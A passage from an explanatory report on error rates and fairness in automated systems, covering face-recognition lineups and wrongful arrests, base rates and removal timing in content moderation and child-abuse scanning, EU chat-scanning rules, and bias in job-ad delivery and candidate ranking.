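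Some lineups contained the culprit. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger a matcher found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photos. The five fillers for each culprit stayed the same.

| Lineup | Picked culprit | Picked lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Mean confidence of those who picked someone (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 54.9% | – | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
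| Lookalike from 500 photos | – | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photos | – | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Lookalike from 24,000 photos | – | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

With the smallest gallery, the lookalike attracted only slightly more picks than an average filler (8.2% against about 6.4%), but with the largest, he attracted more than twice as many (20.2% against 8.5%). Picking a filler does little harm because police know that person is innocent, but picking the lookalike can send him to jail.

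The confidence results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Students who picked someone were more confident with the 24,000-photo gallery than with the 5,000-photo one, but not significantly more than with the 500-photo one. The averages also include students who picked a filler, so they do not show how confident students were when they picked the lookalike. Confidence was still highest when the real culprit was present, so it remained a useful but imperfect guide to whether a witness was right.

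There are also reasons for caution about the main result. Wrong picks barely changed when the gallery grew tenfold, from 500 to 5,000 photos, but more than doubled when it then grew less than fivefold, to 24,000. The largest gallery came from a later release of the MORPH database than the other two, so the increase may partly reflect a difference between the releases. Only six lookalikes represented that gallery, so one or two striking resemblances could account for much of the increase. Although the researchers had cleaned both releases, a "lookalike" might have been the culprit himself if the later release still listed the same man under two identities.

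All the faces belonged to Black men, and one matcher, ArcFace, chose every lookalike. The students studied the culprit's face for minutes, without fear, and had to remember it for about one minute. Real witnesses often get only a glimpse and see the lineup weeks later, but they may also hesitate more before accusing somebody. Argueta and colleagues expect a larger effect with police galleries, which can hold thousands of times as many photos. This is plausible because such galleries contain closer lookalikes, but nobody has measured it. They also doubt that having an examiner choose from the top candidates would change the overall conclusion, but they did not test that either.

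### The warrant and the arrest

American police need *probable cause* for an arrest, which means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. A judge may see a witness's identification as strong grounds, but its strength depends on how the police found the suspect. With 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, witnesses who chose as the students did would pick about 55 of the guilty ones. If the innocent suspects were lookalikes from the 500-photo gallery, witnesses would also pick about 8 of them, and 87% of the picks would be right. If they came from the 24,000-photo gallery, witnesses would pick 20 of them, and only 73% of the picks would be right.

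A judge can take this into account only if the police disclose the search and explain it. Argueta and colleagues know of no jurisdiction that adjusts the use of lineups, or the weight they carry, to the size of the gallery. Robert Williams's lawyers say the person who picked his photo had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the surveillance video. She compared the same image and face that the software had compared, but the police could present her choice as a witness identification.

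Dillon's case may have followed a similar course. The sheriff's office blamed the arresting officer for treating a search result alone as probable cause, but Argueta and colleagues include Dillon among the people a witness also picked from a lineup. If that is right, the officer had two pieces of evidence, but both came from the same resemblance.

After the arrest, prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts can still find the mistake, but by then the harm has begun. Chris Gatlin, another man on the researchers' list, spent more than a year in jail. The victim had raised doubts about the case.

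### How often it happens

The American Civil Liberties Union counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by late May 2026. The known total in March was nine, and it rose as new cases came to light, some from earlier arrests. Argueta and colleagues also name nine people, but they list only cases in which a witness made a mistake at a lineup.

These are minimum numbers because they include only people who found out about the search and then went to a lawyer or a journalist. Nobody knows how many searches American police ran over the same years, so a dozen arrests could have come from thousands of searches or millions, and there is no way to tell whether arrests per search have fallen as matchers have improved.

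Britain has better figures for searches than for what follows them. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a vendor of face comparison software, reports HMICFRS's total of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74%, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. Police chiefs recorded a rate of 56% before their dispute over the threshold in 2024. The increase suggests that most searches do not use the strict setting, unless the two figures cover different databases. HMICFRS's inspectors found that forces do not always record how they use the results, so no one can say how many of the possible matches were correct or how many people the police questioned or arrested as a result.

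### Would a confirmation rule be enough?

Supporters of face recognition can argue that a simple rule requiring police to confirm every match with other evidence before making an arrest would remove the danger. A false match would then waste some police time but would not harm the innocent person, so police could benefit from the leads even if the matcher made many mistakes.

The argument is sound if the other evidence is independent of the face. The chance that a false candidate ends up under arrest after a review and a lineup is

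*P*(arrest) = *P*(examiner picks him) × *P*(witness picks him, given that the examiner did)

where police arrest everyone who fails both checks. The second factor is larger than a witness's average error rate, because the examiner has already selected the people who look most like the culprit. Suppose that 10 of 100 false candidates are near doubles of the culprit and 90 resemble him only vaguely. The examiner picks 9 of the doubles and 9 of the others. A witness would pick 60% of the doubles and 5% of the others, or 10.5% on average. If the two checks were independent, about 2 of the 100 would face arrest. In fact about 6 would, nearly all of them doubles.

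Suppose the police used phone records instead of the witness, and the records wrongly placed an innocent person at the scene 1% of the time, whatever he looked like. Of the 18 people the examiner picked, the police would arrest 0.18 on average, or about one in every 550 false candidates. Requiring this kind of evidence could therefore prevent far more wrongful arrests than a modest improvement in the matcher, while accepting a lineup as confirmation could leave most of the risk in place.

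The known cases fit this analysis. Williams, Woodruff and, apparently, Dillon all went through a lineup, so a rule requiring only some confirmation would not have protected them. The American Psychological Association's guidelines recommend that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone of the specific crime before putting that person in a lineup. Indiana has a similar law, which took effect in 2026. Police there who identify a suspect with face recognition "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" to support the belief that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

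Detroit accepted similar rules in 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a lineup that follows directly from one. They also need independent and reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold such a lineup.

The effect of these rules depends on what officers accept as other evidence. If the suspect has the same build as the man in the video, that is only a further resemblance, which many innocent people share. Where someone lives is independent of his face but is weak evidence in a large city. Officers who already believe they have the culprit may also find weak evidence convincing, much as volunteers' ratings moved towards a verdict they had just seen. Rules about arrests and lineups also don't protect people whom police stop, question or search because of a match.

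Police must also know and follow the rule. British policy already treats matches as leads, but the inspectors found investigators who did not know this. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found lower compliance in searches of stored images than in live recognition. The regulator called for better training, senior oversight and record keeping. Without records, a supervisor cannot tell whether an officer found independent evidence before an arrest or only afterwards.

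Nobody has yet shown that any of these rules reduces wrongful arrests. Indiana's law is too new, and known cases are so rare that a count from one city can be misleading. If a city has one known wrongful arrest every two years on average, it has a 37% chance of seeing none in the next two years even if a new rule changes nothing. A convincing test would compare similar police forces with and without the rule, and follow every search to find out whom the police questioned, whom they arrested and who turned out to be innocent. It would also have to count the guilty people who were not arrested for lack of other evidence, because a strict rule would probably increase their number.

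British police run nearly 300,000 searches a year and could provide the data for such a test if forces recorded what happened after each one. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' findings, the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee how police use the technology.

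## Content moderation when violations are rare and removal comes late

Social media companies check almost everything their users post, whereas police usually search for a face because a crime has occurred. Very little of what users post breaks the rules, so even a good classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) can produce mostly false alarms. The speed of removal also matters, because a harmful post does its damage while people are looking at it.

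### The path of a post

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook handled comments that might incite violence. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so other users saw them only if they changed a setting to show all comments. It immediately deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors. Repeat offenders also could not post for a day. Users could report comments that scored too low for automatic action.

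Automatic removal works best for clear categories such as spam or copies of known images. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) explains that ambiguous posts go to human reviewers, who often see them only after they have become popular or drawn complaints. If the company removes a post, its author can usually appeal.

Users may see a threat or an image of abuse that the company should have removed, or the company may remove a lawful post that broke no rule. A higher threshold reduces wrongful removals but exposes more people to violations. People also see violations when a correct flag comes too late, which no threshold can fix. In private messages, a wrong flag can do harm even if the company removes nothing, because a stranger may read the message to check it.

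### Ten million messages

Suppose a service scans 10 million messages and one in 10,000 breaks the law. Its classifier detects 90% of the 1,000 illegal messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 900 correct flags and 99,990 wrong ones, so precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 0.9%. Cutting false positives to a tenth would raise precision only to 8.3%. Detecting all 1,000 illegal messages while still wrongly flagging 1% of the others would raise it only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

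The result changes if people check the flags. The last two columns below show the result if reviewers confirm every correct flag and clear 99% of the wrong ones.

| Classifier | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Wrong flags after review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 1,000 | 47% |
| Ten times fewer false positives | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% | 100 | 90% |
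| A hundred times fewer | 900 | 1,000 | 47% | 10 | 99% |

So a classifier can be wrong in 92% of its flags and still be a large improvement if reviewers check those flags well. At one minute per flag, it also cuts review time from about 1,680 hours with the original classifier to about 180. But the assumption about reviewers is generous. With the original classifier, only one flag in 112 is correct, and people who clear flag after flag may start to miss real violations. The passport officers in the earlier experiment were wrong about half the time, though their task was harder.

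### Scanning for child abuse material

Real base rates can be much lower than one in 10,000. In 2024 Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified just over 26,000 as child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). That is about one in 370,000, although the true share would be higher if Microsoft missed some. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about 96 million items.

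Providers avoid this mainly through *hash matching*, which converts each image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. Innocent photos very rarely match. This method cannot find new abuse images or *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, so some providers use AI classifiers for those.

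The Commission collected the error rates that providers reported.

| Provider | Method or target | 2023 | 2024 | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matching | 1.14% | 0.54% | A flagged item that reviewers did not confirm |
| Yubo | New images and grooming | 20% | 13% | A flagged case on which moderators took no action |
| Meta | All methods together | 0.32% | 0.12% | An item that Meta acted on and later restored |

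Google's and Yubo's figures for 2024 imply precision of 99.5% and 87% respectively, far better than in the worked example. A narrow tool can therefore be precise even when violations are very rare. Meta's figure is not comparable because it leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged, and users appealed against about 5% of its 1.5 million actions that year. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate. The providers' error figures also leave out the material they missed.

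Between 2023 and 2024, the number of items Google wrongly flagged fell from 18 to 10, but the number of suspended accounts it reinstated after an appeal rose from 10 to 19. These numbers are tiny, and the rise has possible innocent explanations. Google may have become better at correcting its mistakes, or some suspensions may have begun with flags from other tools. Still, reinstatements reflect what happened to users more directly than an error rate does.

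### What the police can process

American law requires platforms to report any child abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. The center tries to locate the user and forwards the report to the police, often in another country. The Stanford Internet Observatory's April 2024 paper, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, called this system "enormously valuable" because it leads to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders, but found that police could not reliably tell which reports to investigate first.

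Newser's *AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse May Swamp Tip Line* describes research based on interviews with 66 people, including police officers and platform staff. Some reports were false alarms, and others concerned widely shared memes. The researchers proposed that platforms label the memes so that police could distinguish them from more urgent cases. A more precise classifier would not make this distinction, because a meme that contains an illegal image is a correct match even though it may give police no information about a child in danger.

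European figures also show a wide gap between reports and results. The Commission gives these numbers for Denmark:

| Year | Reports received | Cases opened | Children identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,556 | 2,474 | 132 |
| 2023 | 9,938 | 2,278 | 57 |
| 2024 | 10,918 | 2,097 | 105 |

Reports rose by 44% in two years while cases fell by 15%. The cause could be a shortage of investigators, worse reports or several reports about the same person, and the figures don't show which. There is clearer evidence of a backlog in Sweden, where police ran a national operation in 2023 to deal with reports they had not prioritised, some of them from 2018. If there are too few investigators, a classifier that finds more material may only lengthen the queue, but one that helps to rank the reports could help children sooner.

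Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children from them. In Finland, the number of identified children rose from 526 in 2023 to 1,045 in 2024, while reports fell. These figures are a poor basis for comparing countries because some include children whom police found in other ways. A report can also be useful without identifying a child, for instance by leading police to someone who collects such images.

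Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, quotes the Commission's admission that it cannot yet establish a "clear link" between convictions and providers' reports. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he also cites an error rate of 50–75%, which he attributes to German police and a former EU commissioner. Such estimates may be so much higher than Google's partly because they count something else. Swedish authorities told the Commission that not all the reports they receive describe a crime under Swedish law, so a match can be correct by the provider's standard and still be useless to the police.

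### The EU's scanning rules

European privacy law restricts scanning private messages, and providers have relied on a temporary exemption. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption lapsed on 3 April, and a new one took effect only after EU governments adopted it in July. Providers may now scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

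Encryption can affect the number of reports more than any change in accuracy does. According to the Commission, reports about EU users from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. The American center attributes the worldwide decline in reports partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning.

EU negotiators are still arguing over permanent rules. At least nine governments want to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, among specific users and with prior approval. The two sides had not agreed by 2 December 2026, six days before the talks were due to end (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung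 der Überwachung*). Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had just proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow messages to be scanned on people's phones before they are encrypted. Nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

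The outcome will affect precision even if the software stays the same. Searches for known images can use hash matching, while searches for new images and grooming depend on classifiers, which in Yubo's case are wrong far more often. Limiting searches to suspects would raise the base rate, and therefore precision, but would miss offenders whom nobody suspects.

### Removal after most people have seen the post

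On public platforms, a correct moderation decision can come too late. Goldstein and colleagues measured the delay on the Facebook pages of 2,551 American news publishers and commentators, using a dataset that other researchers had collected through daily checks. The dataset happened to cover the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Of about two million posts published between mid-December 2020 and mid-January 2021, 10,811 later disappeared.

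To estimate how much *engagement* (reactions, shares and comments) each removal prevented, the researchers looked at posts on the same page that had stayed up. They calculated how much engagement those posts typically gained after the age at which the removed post was last seen. Posts receive about 90% of their engagement within 30 hours.

| When Facebook removed the posts | Posts removed | Median age when last seen | Engagement prevented |
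|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December – 3 January | 3,843 | 21 hours | 21.2% |
| 4–11 January | 1,171 | About the same | 25.8% |
| 12–15 January | 2,300 | 24 hours | 14.9% |

The table excludes posts that disappeared along with their whole page. Facebook began to remove many older posts after it announced a ban on "Stop the Steal" content on 11 January. Posts that were more than 30 hours old when they were removed in the last period had already received nearly all the engagement they would ever get, and removing them prevented only 0.6% of it. That week would have looked like Facebook's most effective if measured by the number of posts removed.

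The researchers could not see who had deleted a post, but they argue from patterns in the data that Facebook removed most of them. Their method slightly overstates the effect of each removal, since a post may have stayed up for up to a day after they last saw it. But the data exclude posts that Facebook blocked before publication and some that it deleted within hours, which understates the effect of moderation by a larger amount. Facebook's moderation as a whole therefore probably prevented more than 21% of the engagement with violating posts. The study also measures engagement instead of views, and it covers only news pages and a single month in the winter of 2020–21. Late removal may be more useful for images of abuse, which can circulate for years and harm the person shown each time someone sees them.

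A simple calculation separates the effect of accuracy from that of speed:

share of views prevented = share of violating views on posts the company removes × share of those views still to come

Suppose a company's classifier catches posts that would account for 80% of violating views, and the company removes them when 21% of their views are still to come. This prevents about 17% of violating views. A better classifier that catches posts accounting for 95% of violating views would raise this to 20% if removal were no faster. Keeping the old classifier but removing the posts when half their views are still to come would prevent 40%.

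However, better accuracy could also speed up removal, because a company may trust a more precise classifier to delete posts without waiting for a reviewer. Companies could also give popular posts priority. In the first period of the study, 61 of the 3,843 removed posts had gone viral, but they accounted for 45% of the engagement with removed posts. Facebook took longer to remove them than the others. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest slowing the spread of posts to leave more time to check them.

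### Meta's figures since January 2025

Platforms publish several measures of their moderation, some of which reflect people's experience more closely than others. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* uses *proactive rate* to mean the share of violating content the company acted on that it found before any user reported it. If Meta removes 100 posts and found 95 of them before any user reported them, the rate is 95%, whether it missed ten other violations or 10,000. *Prevalence* estimates how much of what people view breaks the rules, based on samples that reviewers label, and is the closest of these measures to exposure. Enforcement mistakes measure wrongful removal.

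In January 2025, Meta relaxed its hate speech rules and changed its enforcement to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By the first quarter, it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content stayed "largely unchanged for most problem areas", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The exceptions were violent content and bullying and harassment, which increased on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% by the next quarter.

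Meta's first figures for precision came in the third quarter. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports that precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% worldwide since January. Even so, Meta counted over 52 million false positives on the two platforms in three months. Prevalence had risen for nudity and violent content on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes Meta attributing the increases largely to changes in how it trained reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples.

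Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision in the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, and again describes prevalence as consistent. Instagram's rise from the high eighties suggests a real drop in the share of removals that are wrong. The large fall in the number of mistakes during 2025 is harder to interpret, because Meta also removed less. If a company goes from deleting 100 posts, ten of them wrongly, to deleting ten posts, one of them wrongly, its mistakes fall by 90%. Its precision stays at 90%, and it leaves up 81 violations that it would once have removed. Meta published no precision figures for the period before the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from better decisions and how much from fewer removals.

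Prevalence rose less than it should have if Meta had simply stopped removing violations, which is some evidence for Meta's account. But prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid, so when Meta relaxed its hate speech rules, some posts stopped counting even though the people they insulted still saw them. Prevalence is an average over all views, so a campaign against one person hardly changes it. It also depends heavily on the people who label the samples, as the change in reviewer training showed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is deploying more advanced AI for enforcement and will also use AI to measure prevalence in its next reports. If the two systems make similar errors, the measurement may also miss the violations that enforcement misses.

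These reports give before-and-after figures from a company that changed its rules, enforcement and measurement in the same year. None of them compares users under the new system with similar users under the old one.

### How deletion affects later behaviour

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, found a way to make such a comparison for automatic deletion. Comments that score just above the deletion threshold are almost the same as those just below it, but Facebook is much more likely to delete the ones above. If what happens next differs sharply between the two groups, the deletion is probably the cause. The researchers applied this method to 412 million comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022.

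Deletion reduced later rule-breaking in threads with at most 20 comments. In threads just below the deletion threshold, Facebook went on to hide or delete about 1.5 further comments, and a deletion reduced that number by about 0.95. Most of the effect remained when the researchers excluded the person who wrote the deleted comment, so other people in the thread were also breaking the rules less. One reason is that deletion shortened the conversation by about 13 of the 28 or so comments that would otherwise have followed.

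Deletion also changed how commenters behaved afterward. First-time offenders just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the next week, and a deletion cut this by about half. It also reduced the number of comments they wrote from about 13 to 8. After four weeks the researchers could no longer detect an effect on how much people commented, but the reduction in rule-breaking persisted. Rule-breaking fell similarly among repeat offenders over most of the periods studied.

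The study found no significant effect of deleting comments in threads that already had more than 20 comments. Hiding comments had no significant effect on threads or authors, though it may still reduce exposure, which the study did not measure. The study may underestimate the effects of deletion because Facebook had hidden most of the comparison comments rather than leaving them alone.

This is stronger evidence of a benefit than Meta's own reports provide, and the system acts within moments of a comment's publication, so Goldstein's problem of late removal hardly arises. But the benefit comes from deleting comments, and the study did not compare an older classifier with a newer, more accurate one. It also measured rule-breaking by Facebook's own interventions, so people who learned to word their threats in ways the software missed would appear to have stopped making them. Some comments near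 the threshold had probably broken no rule, and the system harmed the people who wrote them by leading them to write a third fewer comments that week.

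## Hiring tools as one step in a chain of selection

A tool that ranks résumés handles only one step in hiring, whereas Facebook's software can delete a comment by itself. People first have to see the job advertisement and decide to apply. After the tool ranks the applicants, a recruiter chooses whom to interview and a manager chooses whom to hire. These other steps limit how much a better ranking can change who gets the job.

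### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who pass a step. Under a rule of thumb they published in 1978, US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that the procedure puts the group at a disadvantage. A procedure with adverse impact can still be legal if the employer shows that the job requires it.

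Suppose groups A and B each contain 10,000 people who could do a certain job equally well. An employer advertises online, a tool screens the applications, and managers interview everyone who passes.

| Step | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio, B to A | Left in A | Left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the advertisement and applies | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Passes the screen | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 1,000 | 400 |
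| Gets the job after the interview | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 400 | 120 |
| Whole chain | 4% | 1.2% | 0.30 | 400 | 120 |

The screening tool just meets the four-fifths rule, yet group B gets only 30% as many jobs as group A. The final ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, so small gaps compound. Three steps that each just met the rule, with a ratio of 0.8, would give a final ratio of 0.51.

If the vendor corrects the tool so that it passes 50% of both groups, group B gets 150 jobs instead of 120, and the final ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.375. That is a real gain, but even a tool that passed every applicant from group B and still rejected half of group A would not close the gap, because the ratio would only reach 0.75. The largest gap opens before anyone applies, so an employer who counts only from the applications onwards would miss it and calculate a ratio of 0.60 before the correction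 and 0.75 after it.

The gain could also be smaller than 30 jobs. The calculation assumes that managers hire the 100 extra people from group B as often as the others they interview. If they hire only one in ten of the extra people, group B gets 130 jobs and the ratio is 0.325.

Later steps can also offset an unequal earlier step. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about promotions in a state agency, Black candidates passed a written test at 68% of the white candidates' rate. The agency then promoted Black candidates at about 1.7 times the white rate. The Court held that this final result did not excuse the test, which had kept individual candidates from being considered. A tool's selection rates therefore matter in law, even though they are a poor predictor of who gets the jobs.

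### How fair parts can make an unfair whole

In the worked example, each step treats the groups unequally. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that a gap can arise even if every part is fair. Their strict definition of fairness requires that people who are equally suited to a task have the same chance of a good result.

Their main example is online advertising. Imagine a web page with room for one advertisement and two advertisers who want it, an employer and a shop that sells household goods. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with a probability of 80%. The shop bids for Ana with a probability of 70% and for Ben with a probability of 20%, because Ana buys more household goods. When both advertisers bid, the shop offers more and wins. The chance of seeing the job advertisement is then

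Ana: (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 24%

Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 64%

The employer treats Ana and Ben the same, and the shop has a legitimate reason to treat them differently. A more accurate estimate of who is qualified would not help Ana, because the employer's estimate is already correct.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for almost any two tasks and any rule for choosing a winner, there are advertisers who are fair on their own but unfair in competition. The theorem does not establish how common such advertisers are or how large the gap is in practice. As evidence that the problem is real, they cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of advertising that was meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for some groups' attention.

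An employer who tries to close the gap may only hide it. Suppose the employer sees that too few women get the advertisement and bids more for all women. It now reaches more women without children, but the shop still outbids it for new mothers, who are the shop's most valuable customers. Equal numbers of men and women now see the advertisement, but new mothers still miss it. The employer may be unable to detect this, because the law may forbid it to collect data on who is a parent.

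One remedy is for the website to pick one of the two advertisers at random before either bids and ignore the other. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement 40% of the time. Neither advertiser has to change anything. But the average chance of seeing the job advertisement falls from 44% to 40%, and the space stays empty more often.

### Facebook's audience tool

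Facebook tried to make its job advertising fairer by changing one component. Its Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people, such as current staff, and found similar users. Fair housing groups sued in 2018, and in a settlement the next year, Facebook agreed to use a modified tool for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new tool, Special Ad Audiences, ignored users' age, gender, ZIP code and several other profile fields.

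Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested whether this made the audiences less skewed in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They gave both tools the same lists, each containing 10,000 voters whose sex, age or race they knew from public records. For sex and age, they ran the same plain advertisement for Google's search page to each audience and recorded whom it reached. Facebook did not report race, so they estimated how many people in each audience came from large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina.

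| List given to the tool | What the researchers measured | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only women | Women among the people reached | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Only men | Men among the people reached | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Only Black voters | Share of known Black voters included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Only Black voters | Share of known white voters included | 16.0% | 12.3% |

When the researchers repeated the race test with 20 lists for each group, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller than the old one's. The race results are less certain than the sex results because most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists.

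The skew persisted because other information about users correlates with the fields Facebook removed. If women and men behave differently on the site, a tool that matches users by behaviour will mostly match women with women, even if it has no data on their sex.

Sapiezynski and colleagues also took the role of an employer looking for people similar to its staff. They generated millions of possible email addresses for Facebook staff, 11,000 of which matched real users, and had the new tool build an audience from them. When they ran a job advertisement for that audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans.

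Even a balanced audience did not guarantee balanced delivery, because Facebook's software also predicts which members of an audience will find an advertisement relevant. When the audience was built from random Americans, 72% of the people shown an advertisement for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those shown one for artificial intelligence jobs were men. Changing the audience tool could not have prevented this, because another component caused it. The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. Facebook had removed the inputs it promised to remove, but the audiences stayed almost as skewed as before.

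### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled a case with the US Justice Department and agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements and to change how it delivered those advertisements. The result was the Variance Reduction System, which works on the outcome of delivery instead of the inputs. The system compares each group's share of an advertisement's showings with its share of all the advertisements Meta recently showed to the targeted users. The *variance* is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each have a 50% share of the recent advertisements, but men receive 40% of the showings and women 60%, the variance is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2, or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce the gap.

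Under one of the settlement's targets, the variance by race must stay within 10% for 81% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings. Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which are not subject to such targets.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the first independent test on real advertisements. They placed 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which turned the system on. Half of the pairs measured race. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 of those pairs, and with it, below 10% in all 18. The researchers had to estimate the target from advertisements that the system had already adjusted, which flatters the result. But the audiences themselves also changed a great deal, as an advertisement for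 a hair product shows:

| Label on the hair product advertisement | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |

The estimated target was 42%. The system worked well under the housing label but did little under the employment label, the one that matters for hiring. The employment result is tentative because the researchers tested only one advertisement, which wasn't for a job, on three audiences.

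Across all 36 pairs, turning on Meta's system also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement. The settlement does not prevent this, because it measures balance by how many times an advertisement is shown, not by how many people see it. An advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an advertiser's budget between the groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system, at a lower cost, so the losses came from Meta's design, not from the goal of balance.

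The settlement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta has since been free to change or drop the system for housing, as it always was for jobs.

### Employers who see a fairer ranking

Once people have applied, a website or a recruiter's software often ranks them. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether employers choose more women if the ranking places women higher. They recruited 1,079 online workers to act as employers and showed them real profiles, with the names changed, from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual help. Each participant chose four people, in order of preference, for each of three jobs. Every list had seven men and three women, and TaskRabbit's own order put most of the women near the bottom. A "fair" ranking moved women up to reflect their 42% share of workers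 on the website.

| Job | Women among first picks, TaskRabbit's order | Women among first picks, fair order | Women among all four picks, TaskRabbit's order | Women among all four picks, fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

The fair ranking greatly changed who was picked first but had little effect on who was chosen at all, so it would help most where an employer hires only one person. Much of the benefit came from dropping TaskRabbit's order. When the researchers listed the candidates at random, women received 22.0% of first picks for moving jobs, about two-thirds of the way from the original result to the fair ranking's result.

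The experiment also showed the employers' own preferences. Some participants saw the same lists with the sexes swapped, so that three men had the women's records and positions. In TaskRabbit's order, those men got 17.3% of first picks for moving jobs and the women got 10.3%. With the fair ranking, the women did about as well as the men on first picks but remained slightly behind over all four picks.

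The fair ranking's effect also depended on candidates' records. On the list where women's records were most like men's, it raised women's share of the four picks for moving jobs from 11.9% to 21.6%. On another list, where the men had completed far more tasks, women's share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. Employers had a reason to prefer experience, but some women may have had so little of it because earlier rankings placed them low. If so, a fairer ranking might help more over several years than in one round of hiring, but the experiment could not measure that long-term effect.

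The participants did not spend real money or hire anyone. They also saw all ten candidates on a single page. Real employers may have to scroll through many more, so a higher position could matter more on a real website than it did in the study.

### Recruiters who see a biased recommendation

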